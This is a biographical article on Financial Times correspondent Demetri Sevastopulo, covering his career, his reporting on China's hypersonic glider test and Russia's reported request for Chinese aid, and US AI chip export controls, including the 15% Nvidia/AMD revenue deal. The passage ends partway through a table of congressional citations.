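# Demetri Sevastopulo, US-China correspondent of the Financial Times: career and reporting

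## Education and career up to 2021, and how the US-China post was created

Demetri Sevastopulo is an Irish journalist who covers US-China relations for the Financial Times (FT). He joined the paper in 2002, led its Washington bureau from August 2015, and has been its US-China correspondent since 20 January 2021.

Reporters in Washington usually cover an institution, such as the Pentagon or the White House. Sevastopulo covers China across all of them, and the FT had no such post until he proposed it. In *About me*, the introduction to his online newsletter, he writes that he lands "a lot of scoops" on the subject.

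### Education and first jobs

Sevastopulo grew up in Dublin and took a degree in business studies at Trinity College Dublin, then a master's degree in East Asian studies at Harvard. At Harvard he was also a teaching fellow in Japanese and Chinese history, according to *Demetri Sevastopulo*, a short biography from the Society of Publishers in Asia (SOPA), a trade body that gives yearly journalism awards. He was a senior editor of the Harvard China Review, according to InPublishing's *FT appoints new Washington bureau chief*. He studied Chinese intensively at Beijing University, and Japanese at Sophia University in Tokyo.

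In a May 2022 interview with Kaiser Kuo, host of the Sinica podcast, Sevastopulo said that he lived in Japan for most of the 1990s and got involved with that country before China. The China Project published the transcript as *The scoop on U.S.-China relations*. When the FT promoted him in 2015, it credited him with near-native Japanese, fluent Mandarin and basic Cantonese. He now calls his Mandarin rusty, but doesn't say the same of his Japanese.

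Sevastopulo's first job was at Citibank in Tokyo, where he traded currency derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on an exchange rate. He then moved to Bloomberg News and covered the Japanese economy. The biographies give no years for either job, though the McCain Institute's *Demetri Sevastopulo* places him in Tokyo and Beijing for most of the 1990s.

### Posts at the Financial Times, 2002 to 2021

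He covered Washington for his first seven years at the FT. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, he spent six years covering the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. By his own account, he did so during most of George W. Bush's presidency and the start of Barack Obama's. That leaves about a year at the beginning for his other Washington post, business correspondent. He also worked briefly in the FT's Tokyo bureau at some point before he moved to Hong Kong.

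Sevastopulo told Kuo that during his years covering the Pentagon, some senior officers, including Admiral Mike Mullen, worried about China's military build-up but did not find it sinister. They reasoned that China was becoming a superpower, and that it would be odd for a superpower not to want aircraft carriers. He said this was a minority view even then, and he attributed its decline to China's more assertive conduct at home and abroad under Xi Jinping and to the rapid growth of its armed forces.

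In 2009 he moved to Hong Kong as Asia news editor. He ran the FT's newsgathering across the Asia-Pacific region and was responsible for how Asian news appeared in every edition of the paper and on its website. He later returned to reporting as South China correspondent.

Biographies differ on how long he spent in Hong Kong, apparently because they count different jobs. The Chamber of Commerce gives five years for both of his jobs there, as the FT did in 2015. *Demetri Sevastopulo*, from the 21st Century China Center at the University of California San Diego, gives four years for running the Asian news operation alone and lists South China correspondent as a separate post. The McCain Institute does the same. If that is right, he was South China correspondent for a year or a little more, probably at the end of his stay, since he had arrived as an editor.

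He was back in Washington by January 2015. *FT makes changes to U.S. staff* (Roush, 2015) listed him as the new US political correspondent in a round of appointments that followed Gillian Tett's return as US managing editor. The same round made Megan Murphy Washington bureau chief, in charge of covering the 2016 presidential election. Murphy left the FT within months, and on 6 August the paper gave Sevastopulo her job with immediate effect (Roush, 2015, *FT names new DC bureau chief*). Tett said he was chosen because he knew the town, having begun his FT career there.

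He therefore ran the bureau through both of Donald Trump's first two presidential campaigns and the whole of the first Trump term. He still went out to report. During the 2016 race he spent several days in eastern Ohio, where an academic told him, only half joking, that the North American Free Trade Agreement was less popular locally than Osama bin Laden. Later, after a colleague had repeatedly failed to take up his suggestion of a story on how tariffs were hurting Kentucky's bourbon makers, he pulled rank and went himself. He came away from 2016 convinced that blaming China for the loss of American industry was a potent political weapon, whether or not the blame was fair. (Automation, he noted, had done some of the damage.)

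China was already a large part of his output. When the FT announced his next post, Peter Spiegel, by then the US managing editor, credited him with breaking the news of Trump's phone call with Taiwan's leader and of the White House's move to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Spiegel was praising his own reporter, and other parts of the announcement are a little generous. It said Sevastopulo had been bureau chief for six years, but the dates put it closer to five and a half. Spiegel also said that Sevastopulo had spent almost as much of his career reporting from Asia as from Washington. At the FT he spent about thirteen years in Washington and about five in Hong Kong, so the comparison holds only if his undated time at Bloomberg was long.

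### How the US-China post came about

The idea went back to his first talks with the FT about a job. He told Kuo that the editors wanted him as an Asia correspondent based in Washington, but they lacked the money and staff at the time, and perhaps the interest, so he "went off and did other things".

By the end of the 2020 election, Sevastopulo had covered two presidential races. The FT would normally send a correspondent to another country at that point, but he needed to stay in Washington, so he pitched a new job. One reporter would follow China policy across the whole US government and cover the Indo-Pacific from the point of view of Washington and its allies. He argued partly that Beijing does not treat issues such as trade and defence separately in its relationship with the US, and that a newspaper should not either. He attributed the FT's agreement to good timing and his background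 in Asia.

This account rests on one man's recollection, and the FT's public explanation was more commercial. Roush (2020), *FT names US/China correspondent and US financial commentator*, reported the announcement on 9 December 2020. In it, the FT presented the "newly created role" as part of a strategy to win more American readers. The job would cover the Biden administration's handling of Trump's tariffs, the fight over the Chinese company Huawei's 5G networks, and military tension in the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea. The two accounts are compatible, since Sevastopulo could have a personal reason to stay where he was and still propose a job that suited the paper's plans. The proposal went through quickly, with the announcement coming only five weeks after the election.

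He started on the day Joe Biden took office. James Politi, until then the FT's world trade editor, took over the bureau (InPublishing, *FT appoints James Politi*).

Kuo introduced him in 2022 as the only reporter at a major outlet whose beat was specifically the US-China relationship, though Kuo qualified this with "to the best of my knowledge". The remark was a host's compliment to a guest, but it is fair evidence that the post seemed unusual at the time to someone who followed the field closely. It does not establish that the post is unique today, since China has grown as a subject in Washington over the several years since.

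The FT kept the post when it enlarged its foreign affairs team in Washington in mid-2025. It divided the team's work largely by region, with one correspondent for the Middle East and Africa and another for Europe, each also reporting on the White House. Roush (2025), in *FT names Chávez its US defense correspondent*, dates one of the appointments, a new defence correspondent, to 31 July. Sevastopulo was to continue leading coverage of China and the Indo-Pacific "across all parts of the US government", according to InPublishing's *FT announces appointments*. He still held the title on 17 March 2026, when he discussed Trump's delayed trip to China with the newsletter writer Bill Bishop, who published the recording as *Sinocism live on US-China relations with the FT's Demetri Sevastopulo*.

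### What the beat involves

Sevastopulo's description of the Biden administration to Kuo, sixteen months into the job, shows why the beat needs to cross departments. He said the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign policy, drove decisions on China. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, worked closely there with Laura Rosenberger, the senior director for China, while Kurt Campbell dealt mostly with allies. Some diplomats at the State Department felt excluded because the leadership saw little use in talking to Chinese officials below Xi. The Pentagon was quieter in public than he had known it under earlier presidents.

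The administration was fairly united on most of this but split over trade and technology. Some officials wanted to lift Trump's tariffs to bring down inflation, while others opposed giving China anything without a concession in return. American companies warned that tough limits on their sales would hurt the United States, but security officials thought the companies paid too little attention to how their products might help the Chinese military. AI chips later became the main case of that dispute. A reporter covering only the State Department would have seen very little of these disagreements.

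Much of Sevastopulo's work depends on unnamed sources. Asked for his secret, he first credited luck, then gave two other reasons. He had spent roughly thirteen of the previous twenty years in Washington, and officials he had known when they were junior had since risen and still talked to him as long as they trusted him. He also argued that by paying for a full-time correspondent, the FT showed people in the Pentagon, the White House and the intelligence agencies that it took the subject seriously. His time in Washington is the most convincing explanation, since he was breaking China stories before the post existed, though the post may also have helped.

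His reporting on the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, a set of economic talks that Biden was about to launch in Tokyo, shows what anonymous sources add. Governments in the region were polite about it in public and, he said, quite dismissive in private, because it offered them almost no new access to the American market. One person compared it to a fried egg without the yolk. Without promising anonymity, a reporter would have heard mainly the polite comments. But readers cannot tell who is speaking or what that person wants, so they have to rely on the reporter's judgement of both.

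Not all of his reporting is exclusive or based on secret information. When the White House offered Southeast Asian countries about $150 million in new programmes that May, several outlets reported it at the same time as he did, and readers asked whether he had meant billion. A month earlier he had published a long critical article on Biden's China policy, in which Paul Haenle of the Carnegie Endowment, a think-tank, warned against an approach to Asia that was all guns and no butter. Some smaller stories describe what officials say to each other in private. After a bad-tempered meeting in Alaska in 2021, the FT reported that China's top foreign policy official, Yang Jiechi, had told Secretary of State Antony Blinken that he looked forward to welcoming him in China. Blinken said thank you, and the Chinese side conferred and asked whether this meant he was coming. He replied that thank you meant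 thank you.

The people he writes about also watch whom he quotes. He told Kuo that he gets text messages asking why when he quotes someone regarded as too soft on China, and also when he quotes someone regarded as too close to Trump. He thought this climate led people in Washington to censor themselves and made policy worse.

### Awards

The Society of Publishers in Asia (SOPA) has confirmed one honour for work connected with the US-China beat. SOPA's *Awards Finalists* (2022) lists the FT's "Chinese Hypersonic Weapon Test" as the Honorable Mention for the Scoop Award, behind the Wall Street Journal's "Inside China's Tech Crackdown" and ahead of a Reuters finalist. SOPA merged the category's global and regional groups because there were too few entries. Sevastopulo had earlier sat on one of the society's subcommittees, according to SOPA's *Subcommittee Members*.

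The awards list credits the newspaper but not the reporters who wrote the story. Kuo identified them in the interview as Sevastopulo and Kathrin Hille, a colleague in Taipei.

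## Two early reports: a Chinese weapon test and a Russian request for aid

Two of the scoops that Kuo asked about in 2022 date from Sevastopulo's first fourteen months as US-China correspondent. Both relied on secret intelligence and unnamed sources. American officers later publicly confirmed most of the first, about a Chinese weapon test, giving a date and a distance. There is still little evidence for the second, about a Russian request for aid.

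### The weapon that flew round the world

On 16 October 2021 the FT reported that China had tested a nuclear-capable hypersonic glide vehicle that circled the Earth and came down about two dozen miles from its target. Sevastopulo and Kathrin Hille cited five unnamed US government sources, according to Stars and Stripes (2021). One person briefed on the intelligence told them, "We have no idea how they did this," a remark The Independent quoted in *China 'fires hypersonic missile that circles globe before striking target'*.

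A hypersonic glide vehicle rides up on a rocket, separates from it and glides back down at more than five times the speed of sound. In NPR's *Behind murky claim of a new hypersonic missile test* (2021), Jeffrey Lewis, a nuclear weapons specialist at the Middlebury Institute, compared it to a space shuttle with a nuclear weapon in the cargo bay and no landing gear. Ballistic missiles are faster, as Sevastopulo pointed out to Kuo, but they follow an arc that a defender can calculate from the launch. A glider is much harder to hit because it can turn during its descent.

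The Chinese rocket first carried its glider into low orbit. The Soviet Union had deployed a similar weapon from 1969 to 1983, the Fractional Orbital Bombardment System, which was designed to send a warhead part of the way round the Earth and then drop it out of orbit. American early-warning radars and missile defences mostly face north, because a missile from Asia would normally come over the Arctic. An orbital weapon could instead come over the South Pole and approach from the side where the US is least able to detect it or shoot it down.

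In early 2022 Sevastopulo spent six days travelling around Australia with Admiral John Aquilino, the head of US forces in the Indo-Pacific. At Alice Springs, near the Pine Gap satellite station, he interviewed Aquilino and two other senior officers. They discussed the need for different sensors in space that could track hypersonic weapons around the Earth.

Other specialists thought the southern route mattered less. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment told NPR that China's existing long-range missiles could already overwhelm American defences. In the Defense News article *Chinese hypersonic missile test unlikely to trigger arms race, experts say*, his colleague Ankit Panda agreed that China did not need the new system for now, but thought Beijing wanted such weapons in case American defences improved. On this view, the test did little to change the balance between the two countries.

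Sevastopulo has never said who gave him the tip. When Kuo asked whether it came from American intelligence, he declined to say, and added that Japan, Taiwan and Australia all had a stake in the matter. In the interview, which The China Project published, he did explain that he then went back through the speeches and congressional testimony of the officials most likely to know: the Air Force secretary and the heads of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, and Northern Command, which defends North America. These already contained parts of the story. One official had said that China had just tested an advanced glider, and another that it might be able to attack the Earth from space.

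Other outlets had recorded remarks that fit this description. In August 2021 General Glen VanHerck of Northern Command told a conference in Alabama that China had "just demonstrated" a "very fast" hypersonic vehicle. On 20 September Frank Kendall, the Air Force secretary, spoke of "the potential for global strikes, strikes from space" and then explained the old Soviet system to reporters. For *'Global Strike From Space;' Did Kendall Reveal Chinese Threat?* (2021), Breaking Defense asked outside analysts about Kendall's claim, and most doubted it. Todd Harrison of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think-tank, thought Kendall might have misspoken. Lewis did not doubt the claim, and neither did a source with knowledge of the issue, who was surprised that Kendall had clearance to mention it at all.

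So the best clue was public for nearly four weeks, and most of the experts who looked at it set it aside. Sevastopulo had a tip, so he could tell which remarks to take seriously. But VanHerck's and Kendall's remarks could only show him that senior officials believed China had flown such a weapon, not that they had read the data correctly, because both men presumably relied on the same American intelligence as his story did. Kendall also backed away from his remarks after the story came out. Bugos (2021), in *China Tested Hypersonic Capability, U.S. Says*, quotes him as saying on 18 October that he had only meant that many things were feasible.

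The FT first described a single test, in August, but amended its account within days. On 20 October it reported two tests, on 27 July and 13 August, according to Bloomberg News' *China Tested Two Hypersonic Weapons Over Summer, FT Reports*.

At about the same time, newspapers around the world repeated a more colourful claim, that the weapon had appeared "to defy the laws of physics". Sevastopulo brought this up with Kuo and said it "of course wasn't true", joking that the FT would have had a much bigger story if China had really managed it. He thought the quotation came from the first article, but the NZ Herald printed it with the news of the second test, so he may have misremembered. The quotation conveyed how startled one source was but gave no information about the technology.

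### What China denied and what the Pentagon confirmed

China's foreign ministry rejected the story on 18 October. Its spokesman, Zhao Lijian, said China had carried out a routine test of whether a spacecraft could be reused. But the date China gave, 16 July, did not match the launch record, according to *Can US missile-defence systems handle China's new missiles?* (2021) in ASPI's The Strategist. NPR found that the maker of China's Long March 2C had announced the rocket's 77th launch in July and its 79th in late August, but not the 78th. The gap in numbering points to an unannounced flight but does not show what was on board, since a secret spaceplane would leave the same gap.

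Acton told NPR that he could believe either version. Tracy (2021), in *De-hyping China's Missile Test*, found the Chinese explanation questionable but objected to people calling the test a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957.

DW's *US general confirms China's advances in hypersonic race* (2021) reports that on 27 October Mark Milley, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, became the first senior Pentagon figure to confirm the test, which he called "very close" to a Sputnik moment. CBS News' *No. 2 in U.S. military reveals new details about China's hypersonic weapons* quotes his deputy, General John Hyten, who answered "close enough" when asked whether the weapon had hit its target. Hyten said the missile went round the world and released a glider that came down in China.

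In March 2022, Admiral Charles Richard, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that on 27 July 2021 the weapon flew 40,000 kilometres, roughly the circumference of the Earth, in over 100 minutes (*Statement of Charles A. Richard*, 2022). The Pentagon repeated the figures in its yearly report on China's armed forces in November 2022 and added that the glider had narrowly missed its target, according to The War Zone's *More Details On China's Exotic Orbital Hypersonic Weapon Come To Light*.

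US officers therefore confirmed the core of the story, including the near miss. All of the confirmation came from the US military, which has an interest in stressing Chinese strength, but the officers were named and spoke on the record, one of them in a written statement to Congress. Richard's passage on China does not mention the reported test of 13 August. A successful test also does not mean that China has a weapon in service. In December 2024 the Pentagon still said only that China was "probably" developing such a system, according to The Washington Times (2024).

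On 21 November 2021 the FT reported that the glider had released a projectile over the South China Sea, with "no obvious target of its own". This is the least certain part of the paper's reporting, but Sevastopulo considers it the most important. He told Kuo that it was what really shocked the Pentagon. Neither the Pentagon nor its research agency, DARPA, understood how China had fired something from a vehicle moving at that speed, and no other country had done it. The Wall Street Journal soon reported the same thing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

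Bugos (2022), in *Chinese Hypersonic Glider Said to Fire Projectile*, collected independent experts' questions about the object. Marco Langbroek, who tracks military satellites at Leiden University, asked whether it was a missile or just a spent rocket stage or discarded service module. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists said the report left her with more questions and asked for better information about the launch and landing sites.

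Richard did not mention a projectile when he described the flight, and The War Zone found almost nothing about one in the Pentagon's report. Officials may have left it out to protect secrets rather than because they doubted it existed. Still, the public evidence for the projectile comes mainly from what unnamed people told reporters, and Sevastopulo described the projectile to Kuo with more confidence than that evidence supports.

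### Russia's request to China

On Sunday 13 March 2022, less than three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Sevastopulo broke the news that, according to American intelligence, Russia had asked China for military aid. Jake Sullivan was giving television interviews for the White House that day and was about to meet China's Yang Jiechi in Rome. (Kuo misremembered the meeting as being in Switzerland.) Russia and China both denied the story.

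The timing looked deliberate. emptywheel's *On the Benefits of Having a Career Diplomat Run CIA* (2022), a post on a national security blog, described an "organized sharing of information" just before the meeting. The post supported this, arguing that exposing China's support for the invasion made that support more damaging to China.

Sevastopulo gave Kuo a messier account. He thought the administration had been planning to give the information to another American outlet, but the FT found out "through different channels" and perhaps upset the plan. He did not think officials minded much. He thought they wanted the request to become public, or were at least happy for reporters to chase it, because China might then hesitate to help. People would be watching, and if Xi Jinping agreed to help, he could not plausibly deny it afterwards.

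Sevastopulo saw this as part of a wider change, which he attributed to Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence. American agencies had usually kept such material secret to protect their spies and methods, but before the invasion they began publishing what they knew about Russia's military build-up, as a warning. He presented this as his impression and did not claim that an official had told him the plan. If he is right, the FT got a scoop but also did roughly what the administration wanted.

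In April NBC News reported that the administration had used declassified intelligence against Russia even when it "wasn't rock solid", as quoted in *In a break with the past* (Johnson's Russia List). One US official told the network that the intelligence did not have to be solid because it was more important to get ahead of Vladimir Putin. The main example was a warning that Russia might use chemical weapons in Ukraine. NBC's reporter, Ken Dilanian, had also pointed to the story about Russia's request to China, according to Jacobin's *The Biden Administration Fed the Press Dubious Intelligence About Russia* (2022). Jacobin, a socialist magazine, went further than NBC and called much of the released intelligence "dubious to nonexistent".

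NBC's report weakens the case that Russia made the request, but it does not show that Sevastopulo got his story wrong. He reported what American intelligence was claiming, and nothing in NBC's account suggests that the claim was different.

Later events don't settle whether Russia asked for aid. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Year in Review* (2022) found that Beijing had given Russia "diplomatic and economic support" that year, and that finding does not mention weapons. This would fit equally well whether the publicity had scared China off or Russia had never asked. The weapon test was much easier to check than the request, since very few people could know what Putin had asked of Xi. Many observers outside the American government could have seen something fly round the Earth, including, as someone remarked to Sevastopulo, Elon Musk's satellite company.

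### Why officials talk to him

Both stories could be criticised for helping officials who leak for their own purposes. Soon after the first report on the weapon test, the defence publisher Mönch raised this concern in *We Hold China as Our Number One Pacing Challenge*. It suggested that officials' apparent admission that they had underestimated China might be a ploy, because intelligence agencies benefit at budget time when China looks strong. In the Russian case, Sevastopulo himself named the officials' likely motive.

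Sevastopulo said the people who pointed him towards the weapon story took a risk because they thought the public should know how much progress China had made. Others, who had no part in the leak, later told him it was a wake-up call, and he said he hoped it would push Congress and the Pentagon to catch up. Some security officials objected that publishing such information shows China how much the US can see.

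Sevastopulo favored openness, arguing that Washington tends to see China either as an indestructible giant or as a country that only copies and steals, and that better information corrects both views. To show the scale of China's effort, he cited a public count of 10 or 11 American hypersonic tests and 280 Chinese ones. The figures are informative, but they are also useful to anyone who wants more money for American weapons. Hyten had made much the same comparison in the CBS interview where he said the test should create a sense of urgency.

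A self-interested source can still be right. China had flown a glider round the world, whatever the sources for the weapon story wanted. The harder problem is that officials choose which facts to release and when, and they can leave out how weak the evidence is.

Two of the reasons Sevastopulo gave for his access, luck and the FT's investment in the post, have no bearing on this objection. Long acquaintance and trust partly answer the fear that officials will lie, since a source who expects to deal with the same reporter for years has something to lose. But an official he has trusted for a decade can still choose which true information to give him and when to give it, such as the day before a summit.

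That requires evidence his sources do not control. In the weapon story he had the public testimony, which at least came before the tip was published and was given by officials who were accountable for it. In the Russian story, the "different channels" suggest that the White House did not simply give him the news, but they could all have drawn on the same piece of intelligence.

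## How AI chips became part of the beat

Chips became a central dispute between the US and China in October 2022, less than two years after Sevastopulo became US-China correspondent, but he was already covering the underlying argument. Outsiders can check stories about AI chips more easily than stories about secret intelligence, because the US government has to tell companies what they may sell abroad, and the companies have to tell shareholders what the rules cost them.

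### Technology before the chip controls

When the FT announced the post in 2020, it listed the fight over Huawei among its subjects. In his May 2022 interview with Kuo in The China Project, Sevastopulo said American intelligence officials were "incredibly worried" about some of China's work on technology. His example was quantum computing, which uses the physics of very small particles to do certain calculations far faster than ordinary computers can. Officials feared that if China led the world in quantum computing, Beijing could decrypt American spy agencies' communications.

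He was describing the officials' view, gathered from their public testimony and private conversations. He thought their distrust of China was still growing under Biden. He said they used more polished language than Trump had but were heading in the same direction.

The split over trade and technology that he described to Kuo was partly about what American companies should be allowed to sell to China. He did not single out chips, but five months later the government sided with the security officials and restricted chip sales.

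### How the controls work

Export controls are government rules that forbid selling certain goods or technology abroad without permission. In the US, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers most of them. A company that wants to sell a controlled product to a given country or buyer applies for an export licence, which officials may grant, refuse or grant with conditions. On 7 October 2022 the government extended these rules to the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips, to keep both from China.

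Developers train an AI model by feeding it enormous amounts of text or other data and adjusting its billions of internal numbers until its predictions improve. Each calculation in this process is simple, but there are so many that developers divide them among thousands of chips working at once. A company with weaker chips needs more chips, electricity and time. It also needs chips after training, because every answer the model gives requires more calculations.

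The 2022 rules banned only chips that exceeded two limits, one on processing power and one on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia therefore sold to China versions of its best chips with slower connections. A year later the US government closed that loophole. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new rules, as Lennart Heim, a researcher who studies computing power, explained in *EMERGENCY POD*, an August 2025 episode of the ChinaTalk podcast. AMD's equivalent was the MI308.

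The H20 has roughly a seventh of the processing power of the H100, the Nvidia chip many Western companies were using when the H20 came out, but its memory is faster. When a trained model answers a question, the chip spends much of its time fetching the model's numbers from memory, so the H20 is considerably better at running models than at training them. That makes it hard to say how much the US gives up by selling it to China.

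In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring licences for both chips, which stopped the sales. Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion for H20 stock and purchase commitments, and AMD expected one of up to about $800 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). A Commerce Department spokesperson said the aim was to protect national and economic security.

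Three months later the administration changed its mind. Ray Wang, a semiconductor researcher at the Futurum Group, told Fortune (2025) that the administration had signalled the new licences as part of its trade truce with Beijing. By then China had gained bargaining power by imposing its own export controls on rare earth metals, which manufacturers need for a wide range of electronics.

### The 15% arrangement

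On 10 August 2025 the FT reported that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from selling the H20 and MI308 chips in China in return for export licences. The paper cited unnamed sources, including a US official, and said the administration had not decided what to do with the money, according to Capital Brief's *Trump administration to take 15% of Nvidia and AMD China chip revenues*.

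The story is on Sevastopulo's beat, and he may well have written it. But the outlets that followed it up credited the FT without naming its reporters, and several FT reporters write about chips, so it is safest to call it an FT scoop.

The FT had already reported that the Commerce Department began issuing H20 licences on Friday 8 August, two days after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump. The timing suggested that the meeting had led to the licences, and the Sunday story reported what Nvidia would pay for them. DW, citing the FT, Bloomberg and the New York Times, said Huang had agreed to the payment when he met Trump at the White House.

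Other news organisations confirmed the terms within a day. Bloomberg's *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue* (Lowenkron and Sasso, 2025) cited a person familiar with the matter. Reuters' *US to take cut of Nvidia, AMD chip sales to China* (Freifeld) cited a US official. A US official also told the Associated Press that the FT had got the "broad strokes" right, according to AP News' *Nvidia, AMD to pay 15% of China chip sale revenue to U.S. government* (2025). All of these sources were anonymous, and some may have been the same person. Nvidia said only that it follows the rules the government sets.

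Trump confirmed the deal on Monday, telling reporters that he had asked for 20% and Huang had talked him down to 15%, according to OPB's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip sales to China* (2025). He also confirmed the most sensitive part of the story, that the companies were paying for the licences. He said he had told Huang, "I want you to pay us as a country something," because he was giving Nvidia a release. Sánchez, Doggett and Thompson (2025), three Democratic House members, quoted the remark from CNN in a letter of protest.

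Trump, a party to the agreement, described it on the record, which gave the FT much firmer confirmation than it ever had of Russia's request to China. He was also speaking against his own interest, because the link between payment and licence made the arrangement legally doubtful.

On $1 billion of H20 sales in China, Nvidia would pay the government $150 million. At Trump's first price it would have paid $200 million, so Huang's haggling saved it $50 million for every billion in sales. Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025) described the payment as a portion of profits, but the other reports agree that it was a share of revenue. If the chips sold for $1 billion and cost $500 million to make and deliver, 15% of the profit would be only $75 million, while 15% of the revenue would be $150 million, or 30% of the profit.

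### Objections to the deal

The US constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a 2018 law bars officials from charging a fee for handling an export licence application. Fortune's *'We negotiated a little deal'* (2025), an Associated Press report, called the arrangement potentially unconstitutional. The government had first stopped the sales and then asked for money to allow them, so it would not be very convincing for the administration to argue that the payments were not a tax because the companies had agreed to them. But Nvidia and AMD, which had the best grounds to sue, wanted the licences.

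Opponents also objected on security grounds. Six senior Senate Democrats, including Mark Warner and Elizabeth Warren, wrote to Trump on 15 August urging him to reverse his decision to allow the sales for a fee, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Top Senate Democrats Warn Trump AI Chip Deal with China Raises Legal* (2025). In September, Sánchez and colleagues compared the deal to a "mafia-style shake-down". They wanted BIS specialists to decide on licences by applying technical requirements impartially.

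The Democrats' complaint about the fee is stronger than their complaint about the sales. If the H20 would help the Chinese military, a payment to the US Treasury does nothing to reduce the danger. If it would not, the government had no security reason to withhold the licence. Trump took the second position, calling the H20 "obsolete" and saying China already had it under another name. If he was right, his own administration had cost the two companies billions of dollars in April for little security benefit.

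Whether to sell the H20 at all is harder to decide. Supporters of sales argue that Chinese developers who can buy from Nvidia will keep using its software, and that American companies can spend the revenue on research. Opponents answer that every chip adds to the computing power available to Chinese AI companies and, through them, perhaps to the military. The H20 is useful for running models, which supports the opponents' case. But Chinese companies could also use H20s as a stopgap while their own suppliers caught up, and even an effective ban would give those suppliers more customers.

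### What became of it

The arrangement raised very little money. In late August Nvidia told investors that it had received some licences but had not shipped any H20s under them, and that the government had still not published a rule requiring the 15%. Nvidia's revenue for the quarter still rose by more than 50%, with $41 billion coming from data centres, as Fortune (2025) reported. In the next quarter it sold only about $50 million worth of H20s. A 15% share of all those sales would have been about $7.5 million.

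This was largely because Chinese officials had discouraged companies from buying the H20. In September the country's internet regulator went further, telling ByteDance, Alibaba and other large companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China. Several had planned to buy tens of thousands. The FT reported this in *China blocks sale of Nvidia AI chips* (Wu, Leng and Bradshaw, 2025), citing three people with knowledge of the matter. Sevastopulo did not share the byline. A correspondent covering China policy from Washington can find out which chips the US is willing to sell, but the paper needed colleagues with Chinese sources to learn whether anyone could buy them.

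In December 2025 Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell a much stronger chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers, this time for a 25% cut. According to Capital Brief's *Beijing to limit access to Nvidia's H200 chips despite export approval from Trump*, the FT then reported, again from unnamed sources, that Chinese regulators were discussing how to limit access to the chip. Critics in Washington objected to the sale. A letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, posted on the Senate Banking Committee website, cites an article in which Sam Bresnick and Cole McFaul argue that China wants to build an AI-powered military with Nvidia chips.

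The H200 decision contradicted analysts who had told Fortune in August that the 15% deal was a one-off product of the trade talks. In January 2026 BIS wrote a more flexible licensing policy into its rules, and the administration turned the 25% cut into a tariff on chips that enter the US before going on to China. The tariff was easier to defend in court because the Constitution allows taxes on imports. The FT had broken the news of what looked like an odd private bargain, which became policy within five months.

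By November 2026 the US was tightening its rules again. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres in other countries, which let them use Nvidia chips without importing any. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in overseas data centres that supply Chinese companies with significant computing power. Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans, according to *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). Experts quoted in *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), an AFP report, thought the restrictions would reduce China's access to chips in the short term but give Beijing another reason to speed up work on its own chips.

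### Sevastopulo's views on technology and the rivalry

In the 2022 interview, Sevastopulo said that China does steal and copy "an awful lot" of intellectual property and weapons designs, but that it also has "incredible innovation". Besides hypersonic weapons, he cited financial technology, where he thought China had been well ahead of the US. He was talking about China's technology in general and did not apply this view to AI or chips.

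Sevastopulo didn't expect the world to split into American and Chinese halves. He said global supply chains made that unfeasible and most companies didn't want to go so far. In the chip industry, though, both governments have since pushed towards a split, whatever the companies wanted. The US has restricted sales, and Beijing has told its largest companies to stop buying at least one American product. Still, Nvidia and its Chinese customers kept looking for ways to trade, which is roughly what he would have predicted.

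Sevastopulo explained the rivalry to Kuo by comparing it to a schoolyard. The US is a big kid with many friends, a few of whom it has bullied, and China is another kid who is growing fast, has fewer natural friends and spends a lot of money. The Soviet Union was once the rival, but Americans mostly did not buy Soviet goods. He thought Americans were struggling psychologically to accept a rival that was not about to collapse and that they could not ignore. He thought the US lead was shrinking, but he did not think the country was in decline.

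He also thought it understandable that China wanted more of a say in the rules of the international order, which the US and its friends wrote after the Second World War. But he said Xi Jinping's conduct had made it very hard for anyone in Washington to listen to that complaint. When asked whether the people he dealt with made him hopeful, he said he was an optimist by nature but felt "pretty pessimistic" about relations between the two countries in the short term. He said Washington had many people who knew China well, but louder people who knew almost nothing about it sometimes drowned them out.

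Sevastopulo did not discuss the risks of AI in that interview, and he mentions neither AI nor chips in the introduction he wrote for his newsletter. He has no known public position on AI risk, and the fact that his beat includes chip policy is not evidence of one.

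## How often policy documents cite the reporting

Sevastopulo and his FT colleague Michael Acton wrote the story about the 15% payments. They are credited with that story and the one about the first H20 licences in a note to *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a report by the Congressional Research Service, which does research for members of Congress.

Notes like this one are a way to measure how much policy staff rely on his work, but nobody appears to have published a total. The figures here come from five documents, which show how people in Congress use his stories but are far too few to estimate how often. Of the 85 notes in those documents, four name Sevastopulo, and together they cite five of his stories.

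### The counts

Apart from the research report, the sample consists of letters from members of Congress. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick* (2026) is about one of them, a letter on Chinese memory chips. In Shaheen (2025), the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee protested against H20 sales. The other two are the September 2025 letter from Linda Sánchez and other House Democrats opposing the 15% deal, and a letter that seven senators from both parties sent to Apple in July 2026.

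| Document | Date | Notes naming Sevastopulo | What his stories support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Research Service report | 19 September 2025 | 3 of 65 | A freeze on new export controls; the H20 and MI308 licences and the 15% terms; a Chinese request for looser controls on memory |
| House Select Committee on China letter | 14 July 2026 | 1 of 6 | Apple's wish to buy Chinese memory chips |
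| Shaheen letter | 29 July 2025 | 0 of 1 | None |
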